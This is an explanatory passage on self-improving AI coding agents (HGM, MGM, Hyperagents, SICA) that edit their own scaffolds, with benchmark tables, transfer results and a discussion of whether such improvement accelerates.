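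In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 problems, HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. This was only slightly above the 59.8% that mini-SWE-agent, the simple human-written program, had scored with the same model.

Later systems also change the evidence an agent receives before it edits itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, point out that DGM and HGM base each edit on one attempt at one task. Their system, MGM, can show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

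In a simplified case, a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a part at random has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the fault. If a second task that shares only three of those parts also fails, picking among the shared parts raises the chance to 1 in 3, provided both failures have the same cause.

MGM and HGM both started at 50.8% on about 60 Polyglot tasks. With the same openly available Qwen model and 200 tests each, MGM reached 93.2% and HGM reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, MGM led by only three tasks. Liu and colleagues note that cost limited how often they could repeat such experiments.

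*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) summarises another approach, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives extra feedback before the full test and evolves together with the programming agent.

### Hyperagents: changing the procedure for improvement

Getting better at programming can make DGM better at editing itself, because editing an agent is a programming task. Improving at another skill, such as writing poetry, won't necessarily make an agent better at changing its own code. DGM also can't change the procedure that proposes its next feature, and people designed that procedure for programming.

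*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with the program's code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and its instructions allow it to change anything in the program. In the main experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

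The researchers ran the system, DGM-H, on two kinds of work at once. In the first, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the second, it wrote reward functions, formulas that tell a simulated four-legged robot how well it is doing as it learns to move. The robot had to walk in the training tasks and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The scores are medians of five runs on a scale from 0 to 1:

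| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by people to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with the meta agent held fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The model scored 0.0 on paper review at the start because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to give a plain "accept" or "reject". DGM-H's lead over the adapted DGM is not statistically significant in either task, but DGM-H reached that level without anyone adapting its procedure.

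On programming, DGM-H did about as well as the original DGM, although it started from a weaker agent. Its score on the full Polyglot set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

### A transfer test with Olympiad mathematics

If the meta agent has become better at making improvements in general, it should also help with tasks it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this on grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and must give the same grade as a human expert.

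They took hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, and let them work on the grading task for 50 rounds. The meta agent could change only the task agent during these rounds, so the test measured the skill it already had. All the task agents began at or near 0.0. The median gains were:

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
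| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The improvement came almost entirely from the meta agent, which is good evidence that the earlier runs had taught it something general. Agents from the adapted DGM gained nothing in the same test. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, because the starting agent again failed to answer in the required format, and the untrained meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 rounds. The figure of 0.630 therefore reflects learning the format as well as learning to grade.

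The meta agents had also built ways to keep records, without any instruction to do so. One wrote a performance tracker that stores the score of every version and calculates a trend:

trend = average of the last five scores − average of the five before them

Averages over five versions are less sensitive to one lucky result than a comparison of the last two.

The agent also added a memory for its conclusions and plans. In one entry, it noted that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced, and it suggested combining the two. In a later entry, it recorded that version 66 had gone too far the other way and accepted 94% of papers, which reduced its accuracy to 52%. The meta agent could read these notes before making its next change. They work much like the memory file in Claude Code, except that the agent built the system that stores them.

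### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

A scaffold that took two weeks to develop is more valuable if it also works with next year's model. The researchers froze the finished scaffolds and tested them under new conditions:

| Scaffold developed with | Tested on | Starting scaffold | Finished scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
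| The same | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| The same | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| DGM, Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| The same | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| The same | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| HGM, SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini | New problems from SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| HGM, Polyglot, Qwen | SWE-bench Pro, Qwen | 16.7% | 13.3% |
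| MGM, Polyglot, Qwen | SWE-bench Pro, Qwen | 16.7% | 26.7% |

The largest gain reflects the weakness of the starting scaffold as much as the quality of the finished one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored no higher with the starting scaffold, probably because the crude editor was holding it back. Replacing that editor would help any model with the same difficulty.

On Polyglot, by contrast, the two Claude models each solved only three more of the 225 tasks with the DGM scaffold than with the starting one. Both had already scored more than twice as high as o3-mini with the starting scaffold. Apparently, the search had mainly fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude didn't.

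HGM's transfer to SWE-bench Lite is a stricter test because it covers only the 207 problems that were not in the search set. The final agent solved about 11 more of them than its ancestor and one more than SWE-agent with the same model. With GPT-5, it also solved one more than the best officially checked agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues describe this as human-level agent design. A one-problem difference supports calling the agents tied, but the comparison between agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet leaves open how much each model contributed.

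The last two rows show that a scaffold can do well on one benchmark and still be too specialised. The scaffold HGM developed on Polyglot gained 27 points on that benchmark but did slightly worse than the starting scaffold on SWE-bench Pro. MGM's scaffold gained 10 points on SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues attribute this to edits based on patterns across several attempts, which are less likely to suit only one task. That is plausible, but each scaffold came from one search, and another search with the same method might have found a more or less general one.

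### Fixed weights and the question of acceleration

All these systems change the scaffold around a model but not its weights. The DGM paper considers letting the system rewrite the code that trains the model, but leaves this to future work because of the computation it would take. HGM treats the weights as fixed hardware. If the model lacks an ability that prompts and tools can't supply, editing the scaffold won't help.

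SICA reached such a limit in a second experiment, on mathematics competition problems and difficult science questions. Its starting version averaged 76%. SICA could call the reasoning model o3-mini for help, and that model alone, when set to think for longer, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests. Over several rounds, SICA added a geometry specialist, a checker and other components, with little effect. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of these interrupted reasoning the model already did well.

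An agent can also start far below the limit. MGM rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on Polyglot with the same Qwen model throughout, so missing knowledge in the weights did not cause most of its initial failures. The remaining room for improvement will differ between models, and it seems to be shrinking for the largest ones, as the comparison of Codex with a bare command line suggested.

Gains would accelerate only if each improvement made the next one larger or quicker to find. SICA's best score on SWE-bench rose by 21 points in its first four rounds of editing, by 9 in the next five and by 6 in the five after that. These figures show no sign of acceleration. The agent could still have been becoming a better editor, since gains normally shrink on a test with a maximum score once the easier problems are solved.

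Hyperagents are the best place to look for self-accelerating improvement, because their method of improvement can itself improve. When transferred hyperagents were allowed to edit themselves freely on the grading task, they reached 0.640 after 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started from nothing reached 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave a clear advantage over 50 rounds but little or none over 200. Zhang and colleagues state that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. They also kept the set of tasks fixed, so an agent has less left to gain as its score approaches the maximum.

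Rewriting a scaffold leaves the model's weights θ fixed, while AI research that trains better models changes them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studies how AI affects such research. If help from AI led to better models sooner, model development would be faster, but this wouldn't show that an agent with fixed weights can speed up its own improvement by editing its scaffold.
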